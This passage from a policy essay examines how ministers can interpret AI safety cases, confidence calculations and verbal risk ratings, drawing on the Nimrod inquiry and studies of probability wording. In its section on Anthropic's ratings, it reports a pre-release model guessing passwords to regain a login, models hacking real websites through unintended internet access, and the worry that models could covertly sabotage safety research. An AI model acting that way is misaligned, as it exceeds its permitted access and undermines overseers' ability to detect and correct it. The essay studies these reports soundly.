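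Testing whether officials can follow a diagram should be easier. A ministry could give half of a group the cyber case as a diagram and the other half a two-page prose version, with the same mistake in both, and count how many people in each half find it. It would want such a result from readers like its own before requiring diagrams.

### What a lay reader can see

On paper, a safety case suits the four questions well. The developer's claim is at the top, with its support underneath. The defeaters are findings that would change the conclusion, and the assumptions without evidence are part of what nobody knows. Buhl and colleagues argue that this layout particularly helps decision-makers unfamiliar with the system, because it explains why each piece of evidence matters.

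A minister could easily misread the terms in a safety case. The template by Goemans and colleagues defines more than thirty of them in an appendix. One who hears "no uplift" will probably think that the system is no help to criminals, but in the template it means only that the system does not raise an attacker to a higher grade of skill. A system that helps a novice attacker do novice-level work in half the time still provides "no uplift" under this definition.

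The diagram also doesn't show which doubts matter most. Goemans and colleagues discuss eight defeaters and say that someone still needs to work out their relative importance. An expert would probably spend most of her time on whether the system did its best in the tests, but a lay reader sees eight objections that look equally important and has no reason to start with that one. The template also treats every claim as either true or false, although its writers expect developers to be more confident in some claims than in others.

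The most serious problem is that if a developer forgets a whole type of attack, the diagram will still look complete. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. A lay reader can check whether the boxes on the page make sense, but only someone who knows the subject will notice a missing one.

### Who writes, who reviews and who receives

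Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker receives it. Inside a company, the decision-maker may be the board. Under regulation, one public body may both review the case and decide.

The reviewer has to do what the lay reader cannot, which is to check that the smaller claims add up to the larger one and that the evidence supports them, and to repeat some of the tests. Buhl and colleagues say the reviewer needs expert staff, enough time, the power to demand information and access to the model itself. They regard a capable reviewer as one of the most important conditions for using safety cases well, and advise decision-makers not to rely on the cases until the methods are more robust. They suggest a new review body could start by giving advice and gain the power to decide later.

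Somebody also has to keep the case up to date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Australia's national science agency, proposes a registry that would store every approved version, so that officials could see what had changed since the last decision. The researchers point out that many organisations build services on a model that another company owns and updates without notice. A ministry's safety case for such a service could go out of date even though the ministry had changed nothing.

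Haddon-Cave recalled that witnesses at Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had said auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. One former railway inspector said they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. California's licensed auditors could fall into the same habit if the state tells them only to check that companies have followed their own procedures.

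### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, the official inquiry led by Haddon-Cave, judged the aircraft's safety case almost worthless in 2009. The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

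All three of Buhl's roles were filled, at least on paper. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew up the case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session, although about 40% of the risks in it had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the base that flew and maintained the Nimrods knew the safety case existed.

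Anyone at the meeting could have caught this without expertise in fuel pipes by asking how many of the listed dangers were still unresolved. The answer might have been misleading, though. One trap on Kelly's list is a diagram in which the engineers claim to have dealt acceptably with every danger and refer the reader to a separate log, where the details are less straightforward. A minister should therefore ask to see the list of open items itself.

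Haddon-Cave complained in general about "paper safety", where people put their effort into the document instead of the aircraft. Cases were too long, used obscure language, gave trivial dangers as much space as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that an aircraft was safe instead of to find out how it might not be. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted future ones to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He also wanted officials to use PowerPoint less, because it leads an audience "to watch rather than think".

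The British government accepted 80 of the Haddon-Cave review's 84 recommendations, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Safety cases have been harder to shorten elsewhere. Those for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* says that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

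"Home-grown" is the hardest of the six principles to apply to AI. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it, since they flew the aircraft and lived with the risk. Applied literally to frontier AI, this would mean governments writing the safety cases, and few have the staff or the information. A joint laboratory comes closer to his idea, because the states that own it could require its own engineers to write the case, and those engineers would answer to the states' delegates. But ownership would also give the delegates reasons to want the case to conclude that the system is safe.

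### Looking for reasons to say yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases, mainly because of her 2011 working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may not notice evidence that it isn't.

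Reviewers may develop the same bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email exchange between safety specialists, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as arguing that regulators start to think like the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. The cyber template shows how this could happen. The top box holds the answer the developer wants, and every argument below it is a reason to accept that answer. A reviewer who works down the page checks whether each reason is good enough, and may never ask what someone trying to prove the opposite would have written.

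Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, it did not badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. His objection holds only if those engineers really are free of the bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on the same mailing list, gives a first-hand account of companies that presented identical material to safety-case regulators and to others, and reports no systematic difference in how the assessors treated it. This experience is useful, but people are poor at noticing a bias they share. Hobbs (2015) was much more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

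Habli and colleagues defend safety cases in general, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject the common criticism that engineers write the case only after finishing the system, because this is false in established industries. It seems to be largely true for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues reviewed the published work on AI safety cases and found that most of it concerns what a developer can say about a finished system just before release. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. They think a case for a frontier system should likewise cover earlier choices, such as whether to remove material about dangerous weapons from the training data.

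They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss this, and OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require a safety argument at the training stage. A late case still puts a minister in a weak position. She hears that the testers looked for danger and didn't find it when the company has already spent its money and a refusal costs the most. She could ask what the developer changed during training because of the safety case. If nothing changed, the case probably had little influence on how the company built the system.

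One remedy for bias is to have someone argue the other side. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could receive the developer's safety case together with a "risk case", in which a third party sets out why the system may be dangerous. OpenAI's dissent reports are similar, although the dissenter is an employee. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection looks weak because the "risk case" in Haddon-Cave's recommendations was a shorter safety case under a new name, and the UK Military Aviation Authority's account lists only the change of name as rejected. The ministry's decision is therefore no reason to avoid an opponent's written case against a system.

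### Risk reports as an alternative

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research would go further and replace the safety case as the main document. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he asks companies to publish a report that collects all the important evidence about catastrophic risk, whether it suggests more risk or less. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and dangers that there is too little evidence to rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk is. Publicly named independent reviewers would comment on the risk and on whatever the company had blacked out.

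Greenblatt's main concern is the effect on the people who write safety cases. He thinks a researcher assigned to argue that a model is safe will start to think like an advocate. He also expects that a company unable to make a good case would go ahead anyway, so its researchers would be under pressure to produce a bad one. Feakins and colleagues see this as the old complaint about paper safety. They reply that engineers who write a safety case properly gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt wants.

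Greenblatt sets out the best argument against his own proposal. The evidence about a new system may be thin, perhaps because the company did not look very hard. If the company has to make a safety case, it cannot show that the system is safe, and the natural conclusion is that it should stop. If it only has to report what it knows, the same evidence contains no compelling sign of danger, and the natural conclusion is that it can carry on. A company that can choose what to investigate would therefore benefit from only having to report what it knows.

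He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but doubts that this would work in practice. He expects companies to write poor safety cases, and does not think that pointing out the flaws would be enough to make anyone act. Whether it would be enough depends on who decides. A company can ignore the criticism if it judges its own case or if the government has no power to block a release, and then a frank risk report probably gives the public more. A minister who can refuse permission doesn't need to prove that the system is dangerous, only to find that the developer has failed to show it is safe. If she accepted a report that made no claim, she would give up that advantage and have to draw the conclusion herself, which is the part she is least equipped to do.

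She could ask for both, since Greenblatt suggests that a risk report might contain a safety case and criticism of it. Length would still be a problem, as Anthropic's first Risk Report ran to 104 pages. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, points out that the report leaves out some dangers, and proposes a section headed "Risks Not Considered" that would explain each omission, sometimes in a sentence or two. Such a section would be just as useful in a safety case, because the diagram doesn't show which dangers were left out, and the explanations would give a lay reader something to ask about.

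## What does a stated confidence level tell a decision-maker?

In an example with invented figures, two developers each ask a minister for permission to release a system. Her officials estimate that each system has about a one-in-ten chance of being used by criminals to shut down hospital networks. Each release would be worth £1 billion to the economy, and an attack would cost £8 billion. A tenth of £8 billion is £800 million, so each release gains £200 million on average, and the two decisions look identical.

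The minister's officials have high confidence in the estimate for the first system. Three teams tested it for months and agree that a skilled gang could misuse it. Based on years of police records, the chance that such a gang will try is one in ten. More testing would not change that figure, so the minister has to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk.

The officials have low confidence in the estimate for the second system because only one team tested it, for ten days, and got mixed results. Criminals would certainly use the system if it could do what they need, and the officials' best guess is that there is a one in ten chance it can. Six more weeks of tests might settle the question. If they did, the minister could release the system in the nine cases out of ten where it proved harmless and refuse in the tenth, which would raise the average gain from £200 million to £900 million.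 Waiting is therefore worth up to £700 million, minus whatever the delay costs.

When officials say "unlikely, high confidence", the minister has to decide whether to accept a risk they understand well. When they say "unlikely, low confidence", she usually does better to find out more first, or to release the system in a way she can reverse. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about hiring software, explains the difference in risk researchers' terms. Stochastic uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a gang strikes this year, and study can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, which learning more can reduce.

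Confidence in the one-in-ten estimate matters because governments can usually delay or restrict a release, and they will face a similar question about the next system. If a minister had to make a single, irreversible decision today, only the estimate itself would matter. Confidence also matters because the estimate may come from the company that wants approval, and thin evidence leaves that company more room to choose a convenient number. Publishing a model's weights comes closest to a one-off decision, so low confidence matters most just before publication.

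### Seven numbers that multiply to 0.17

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If it was sunny on 19 of every 20 days when she forecast sun, she can forecast sun tomorrow with 95% confidence. The 95% measures how reliable her forecasts are, and she can check it against thousands of past days. AI developers have released few frontier systems and have no catastrophes to count, so they have to build a confidence figure from the parts of their argument.

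Barrett and colleagues tried this on Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check the logic by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Until they have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt, they must treat the claim it affects, and every claim above that one, as unsupported. They assign probabilities only once the logic holds, starting with the lowest claims and working upwards.

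The paper applies the numbers to one small part of the case, the claim that the developer would spot a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three steps, and for each one Barrett and colleagues made up one figure for how strongly the evidence supports it and another for whether that evidence can be relied on.

| Step | Support from evidence | Evidence is reliable | Both |
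|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises its safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh figure, 0.8, is for the assumption that these three steps together are enough. Everything has to hold for the claim to hold, so the product method multiplies all seven figures. The result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

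The other method, the sum of doubts, is more pessimistic. It adds up how far each of the seven figures falls short of 1, then subtracts the total from 1. That total is 1.5, which would make the confidence minus 0.5. Since a probability cannot be negative, the method gives zero.

The individual figures are not especially low, but small doubts add up quickly. If all seven were 95%, the product would be about 70%. To reach 95% overall, each has to be about 99.3%, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. A full safety case has many more parts, and with thirty, each would need about 99.8%. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be extremely hard to achieve for any of these claims, and add that 95% overall may be too low for a high-risk system.

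Investigating doubts raises overall confidence less than a minister might hope. The more important reason for doubt in the example is that some past cyberattacks of new kinds went unnoticed for many weeks, which undermines the claim about detection within a day. If the developer refuted it and the first figure rose from 0.6 to 0.85, overall confidence would rise only from 0.17 to 0.25. The second reason for doubt is evidence that a company did not follow its shutdown procedure because managers were under pressure to keep the system running. Refuting only the second would raise overall confidence to 0.20, and refuting both would raise it to about 0.28.

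A confidence figure of 0.17 measures how well the argument supports the claim that the developer would react within a week. It does not mean that the system has a 17% chance of being safe or an 83% chance of causing a disaster. Even if the developer reacted more slowly, the system could be harmless, because nobody may ever use it for a new kind of attack. Anyone who gives a minister a confidence figure should therefore put the exact claim next to it.

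### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying is correct only if the seven parts are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect how likely the others are to be true. Barrett and colleagues point out that they probably aren't independent here. The same team, budget and research may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so all three would probably succeed if the team is well funded and fail if it is overstretched. When parts are linked in this way, the chance that all of them succeed is higher than the product of their separate chances.

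With these seven figures, overall confidence can be anywhere from zero to 0.6, the figure for the weakest part, depending on how the parts are connected. The paper treats independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This method gives only a minimum for overall confidence, which here is zero and so gives a minister no information.

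In the example, every part of the argument must hold. A developer might instead have two arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough alone. If the developer has 80% confidence in each and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so confidence that at least one holds is 96%. Barrett and colleagues note that this works only if the two arguments rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. If both assume that the system isn't hiding its abilities, one discovery could undo both, and confidence stays near 80%. A shared cause of failure therefore makes confidence in backup arguments lower than this calculation suggests, but when every claim must hold, it makes overall confidence higher than multiplying the individual confidence levels suggests.

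Anthropic's August 2026 argument about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act in ways their developers would object to, makes eight main claims, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The first is that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if that one were false. A reader who treated the eight claims as independent reassurances would therefore be far too confident.

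The product method also penalises careful work. Each additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer that spells out thirty small steps scores worse than one that writes three vague ones. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. A minister shouldn't rank two developers by their confidence figures, because the developer with the lower score might have made its case more honestly.

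Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, had broader doubts. In 2017 they reviewed methods others had proposed for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that the inventors usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer, not a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They showed that the methods could also produce implausible results, and concluded that nobody should use the figures to approve critical systems without further validation. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Assurance 2.0 avoids these problems, but Barrett and colleagues think someone still needs to confirm this.

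The figures that go into the calculation are often experts' guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried using AI language models in place of the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. Other people can rerun such a panel, which is an advantage over human experts who can't explain their hunches. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. A minister might also reasonably want to know that AI systems had helped to estimate the chance that an AI system is safe.

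Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the absolute figure is the least trustworthy result and that the method is best for comparisons. In the example, refuting the doubt about detection adds 0.08 to the confidence figure, while refuting the doubt about shutdown adds 0.03. The exact values mean little, but the developer can use them to decide which doubt to investigate first. A minister could ask for the same comparison and use a short delay to investigate the doubt that matters most.

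A decision-maker could also ask for a different claim. A developer will have trouble supporting a claim that it poses no cyber risk at all. It may have much better grounds for the weaker claim that the chance of damage above a certain amount, which she can choose, is below a certain percentage. A strong claim with low confidence can be less useful to her than a modest one with high confidence.

### Confidence for someone with ten minutes

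Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives a picture with a few words and numbers. By executives they mean people at a company or a regulator who have to approve or refuse a system. At a minimum, the picture should show the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. The calculated confidence in their sample picture is low. They think a realistic cyber case would produce this result, and that the decision-maker would be right to ask about it.

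It is useful to rate the four separately because a low rating on each calls for a different response. If the evidence is poor, the minister can ask for more tests, but if the argument is poor, more tests won't help until someone repairs the reasoning. "Scientific agreement" needs a better name. In the cyber example, Barrett and colleagues use it to mean that third parties such as regulators helped develop the case and reviewed it thoroughly. A minister would probably take it to mean that scientists in general agree, a much bigger claim.

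The paper also borrows from Bloomfield and Rushby the idea of a signed "sentencing statement". In it, the evaluator says that she understands the system and how much depends on the decision, has looked for doubts, and has worked out what evidence would disprove the claim. A minister can use this statement without any mathematics, because it names the person responsible for the judgement, and the minister can ask that person to explain any line.

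Barrett and colleagues also recommend stating a risk as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, to avoid encouraging risk-taking. Patients, for example, accept a drug more readily when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects. But stating only the chance of harm may make people more cautious, and how cautious to be is the minister's decision, so she would be better off seeing both figures together.

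They also suggest plotting the probability of different amounts of damage as a curve, although their own analysis couldn't have produced one. They say designers should test every such visual in randomised trials with its intended audience, and have someone else collect the feedback. They report no such trial of their sample picture.

### Scales that turn words into numbers

Most stated judgements reach politicians as words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and the US intelligence community have each given their words fixed meanings. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203.

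| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

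The two scales use several of the same words for different probability ranges. A 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. A delegate who had read both kinds of report could misjudge a risk by remembering the wrong table. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". In the US scale, each range starts roughly where the previous one ends.

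Neither scale suits the worst AI risks. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything below 1%, and the US scale stops at 1%. Buhl and colleagues used an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year, which is 100,000 times smaller than 1%. On the IPCC scale, a system at that limit and one a thousand times more dangerous would both be "exceptionally unlikely" to cause a disaster.

The IPCC and US intelligence agencies both rate confidence separately from likelihood. IPCC authors choose from five levels, from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Under IPCC guidance, they should not treat confidence as a probability. US analysts use high, moderate and low. Under Directive 203, they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

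The rule that a claim and the doubt about it should go in separate sentences conflicts with what worked well in AISI's letter to the British prime minister, which put both in one sentence. Separate sentences are clearer for someone reading the whole document, but a press officer can easily drop the second one. For a minister whose words will be repeated in public, one sentence that clearly labels both judgements seems safer, such as "we think this is unlikely (under 10%), and our evidence for that is weak".

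Assigning fixed probabilities to phrases like "very likely" helps only if readers know them. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The answers also varied widely between readers, partly according to their politics and their views on climate change. Letting some readers consult the IPCC's table of meanings helped less than printing the range next to the phrase, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

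Budescu and others later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern everywhere. Putting numbers beside the words again brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The participants were members of the public reading about climate, so the size of the effect might differ for a minister reading about AI. It would be surprising to find no effect, though, and adding the numbers takes almost no effort.

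In a study published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser had national security professionals read about hypothetical operations, with the chances given in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. Officials sometimes resist numbers because they fear the opposite effect, that a precise figure will make a politician overconfident.

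The researchers found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving the estimates as numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the worst estimators. This suggests that a minister is probably safer receiving numbers than words, but that the developers and officials who produce the numbers need training and a record of how their earlier estimates turned out. The scenarios were hypothetical and did not involve AI, so the finding is encouraging but not conclusive.

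### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic is one of the few developers to publish an overall rating of risk from its own models. It uses words without number ranges.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| July 2026 | Overall alignment risk, on the release of Claude Opus 5 | "Very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview" |
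| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

The "very low" rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers only to significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable. The main worry is that an AI system with wide access does something now, such as tampering with a company's safety research, that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Ordinary misbehaviour hardly counts. For example, an unfinished version of Opus 5 lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic does not regard occasional acts like this, in pursuit of a task, as reflecting significant risk. A minister who took "very low" to mean that the model rarely breaks rules would misunderstand the rating.

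The wording of the rating could mean a chance of one in fifty or one in a million, and a decision-maker has no table for converting it to a probability. The card does give a "95% confidence interval" of 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5's score of 162.1 on an index of general capability. That interval shows how much the score changes when Anthropic recalculates it with different selections of tests. "Confidence" is a statistical term here, and the interval has no bearing on how far anyone should trust the judgement that the model is safe.

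The July rating also did not show that Anthropic thought the risk had risen since Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it first offered only to certain customers, because the new level still fell under "very low". Three weeks later, on 14 August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, and it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

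thezvi notes that Anthropic's argument relies heavily on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves. Yet in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, its models had internet access that nobody had intended to give them, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. thezvi accepts that doubt about that ability justifies "low" even for a reader who believes every step of the argument.

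The July rating kept the same main word even though the estimated risk had risen. In August the rating moved to a higher word, although the estimate may not have risen. A minister who followed only the words would have missed the increase in July and might have inferred one in August that had not happened.

She might make the same mistake with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. If she saw "low" beside its name and "very low" beside Opus 5, she would conclude that the newer model was more dangerous. It might be, but Anthropic may just trust its own reasoning less than it did in July, and that doubt would apply to the older model too. The August rating also covered an internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and doesn't plan to release, so part of that risk doesn't come from any product she is being asked about. It would help her to ask whether the developer changed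 its estimate of the harm or its trust in that estimate. She might want a safer system or tighter limits on its use if the estimate rose, but better monitoring and a check by someone outside the company if the trust fell.

Choosing a more cautious word when doubt grows is defensible, because a reader with one minute gets a single signal that errs on the safe side. But Anthropic may not have done this throughout the August report. Automated research is the danger that AI systems take over or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes its rating as staying at "low" with noticeably less conviction. If so, Anthropic let doubt change the word for one risk and not for the other. However, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and summarised its claim about automated research as "very low", which would mean that this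 rating rose too. Two careful readers reached different conclusions about whether a published rating had changed, and a number range would have prevented that.

Anthropic's confidence about automated research fell because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", as the trading platform Webull reported, which means that models score so highly that the tests no longer register improvement. According to the Opus 5 card, the model beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the automated research tasks, so the results can no longer show that it falls short of the danger level. Anthropic relies instead on its staff's everyday experience with the model and on internal measures that it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. In February it had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"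 section*. Employees who use a model every day may well be right about it, but a minister would want to know that there were only 16 of them and that they all worked for the developer.

Developers can also handle low confidence openly. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the model as if it could and adds filters to block dangerous requests. This is sensible if the filters work. But confidence ratings depend on assessors knowing the facts about their own safeguards. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Any assurance in that period that the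 filters covered all traffic would have been wrong, even if the company sincerely believed it. The blog post calls the resulting change to the weapons rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

### Odds together with the strength of knowledge

Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk researchers that it is better to give a probability together with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. They suggest grading that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak, using criteria that the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven published in 2009. The criteria are whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there are reliable data, whether experts agree, and whether people understand how the thing being assessed works. An official with no technical training can ask about each of them.

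A stated probability can be a range. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who says that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, instead of saying 40%. They recommend comparing such figures to familiar events. In this case, the evaluator thinks the chance is at least that of tossing two heads in a row and at most that of tossing one. A risk of one in a million is about the chance of tossing twenty heads in a row, which most people would find harder to picture than one or two heads but easier to grasp than "very low".

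Anthropic came close to this format in its first attempt. In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) gave a rating and then said it was moderately confident in two claims supporting it: that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. A minister learns more from this than from the "low" of August 2026 because she can see which claims the company has doubts about, though the report gives no probability.

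A briefing in the full format might read: "The developer thinks its model cannot yet replace its senior researchers. The evidence is the experience of its own staff, because the tests are no longer informative. We put the chance that this is wrong at 5 to 20%, and our knowledge is weak." The figures are invented, but a minister could act on a paragraph like this. From the range she learns how far officials can narrow down the risk, and from the word "weak" that the range itself may be off. She should ask for a harder test run by someone outside the company, because the current tests are no longer informative.

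Wilson and colleagues stress that a grade of "weak" is not a criticism of the assessors. Even a careful study of something nobody understands will have weak knowledge behind it, and a careless study with plenty of data may look strong. If a government treated every "weak" as a failure by the developer, developers would soon stop using the word. Having the independent reviewer assign the grade would help, because the reviewer doesn't need the release to go ahead and loses nothing by admitting how little is known.

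## Do short summaries of key assumptions help officials decide better?

No published trial seems to have tested whether a short list of key assumptions helps officials make decisions about AI. Researchers have tested how officials use evidence about social programmes, and how patients and doctors use short summaries of medical evidence. Their results suggest that a good layout can improve readers' judgement, but that many readers skip information about how good the evidence is. Conveying that information is the main reason to write a summary of assumptions.

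### What officials take from the evidence

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed 1,713 US city and county employees. Each employee saw four tables that each compared two invented programmes, such as two ways of reducing evictions, and chose which to recommend, if either. The tables had 15 lines, including the size of the effect, the cost, the number of people studied and the method of evaluation. The researchers varied each line at random to measure how much it influenced the choice.

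The size of the effect mattered most by far. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Testing a programme with a randomised experiment instead of a focus group (a guided group discussion) raised that likelihood by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Increasing the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 raised it by 3.2 points. Employees also thought programmes with large effects had better evidence behind them, although Spohn and colleagues had varied effect size and quality of evidence separately. The researchers call this a halo effect.

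A minister might make the same mistake with a frontier system. If the developer promises large benefits, she may find its safety tests more convincing than she should. She may also overlook the words "checked by the developer only", as the employees overlooked "focus group", unless the writer explains beside them why that matters.

The researchers also described effects of the same size in different ways. If a programme cuts an eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, an evaluator can report a drop of 1.5 percentage points or 25%. Employees were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the percentage change. Similarly, a developer can report that safeguards cut successful misuse by 90%, or that they cut it from one attempt in 100 to one in 1,000.

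The survey is limited because only 0.7% of the people contacted answered, only 2.5% of those held elected office, and nobody's choice had any consequences. But in the pilots, employees chose in much the same way from tables with fewer than 10 lines as from tables with more than 20, which is a reason to doubt that brevity is enough to improve decisions.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at events and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the others were aid staff and researchers. Participants forecast how much a programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than their forecast, with either a wide or a narrow margin of error, and forecast again.

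In most versions of the analysis, people shifted their beliefs further towards new results when the results were good news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error. Vivalt and Coville modelled what people would believe after six typical studies. Someone who weighed old beliefs and new evidence strictly by the rules of probability would expect a gain of 4.1 points and put the true figure within a range 3.2 points wide. The typical participant would expect 4.5 points and a range only 2.2 points wide. The evidence that people neglect margins of error is weaker than the evidence about good news, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test.

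Participants did respond to uncertainty when they had a decision to make. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a sum of real aid money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Similarly, a minister with low confidence in a safety argument often has good reason to pay for more tests. She may be more likely to consider this if the summary lists further testing as an option.

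Elected politicians may be harder to help than their staff. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, who tended to misread evidence that contradicted their political views. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but it made the bias stronger. This supports using a short summary, though a short one did not remove the bias either.

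*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues) found that Brazilian towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send tax reminder letters if their mayors had been told about research showing that the letters make people more likely to pay. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, so those mayors had less reason to resist the evidence than a minister who hears that a popular product may be dangerous. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme adjusted their views when they saw the evidence, but then wanted fewer experiments. If ministers react the same way, one disappointing test of an AI system could make them less willing to order another.

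### Two aids that changed officials' judgements

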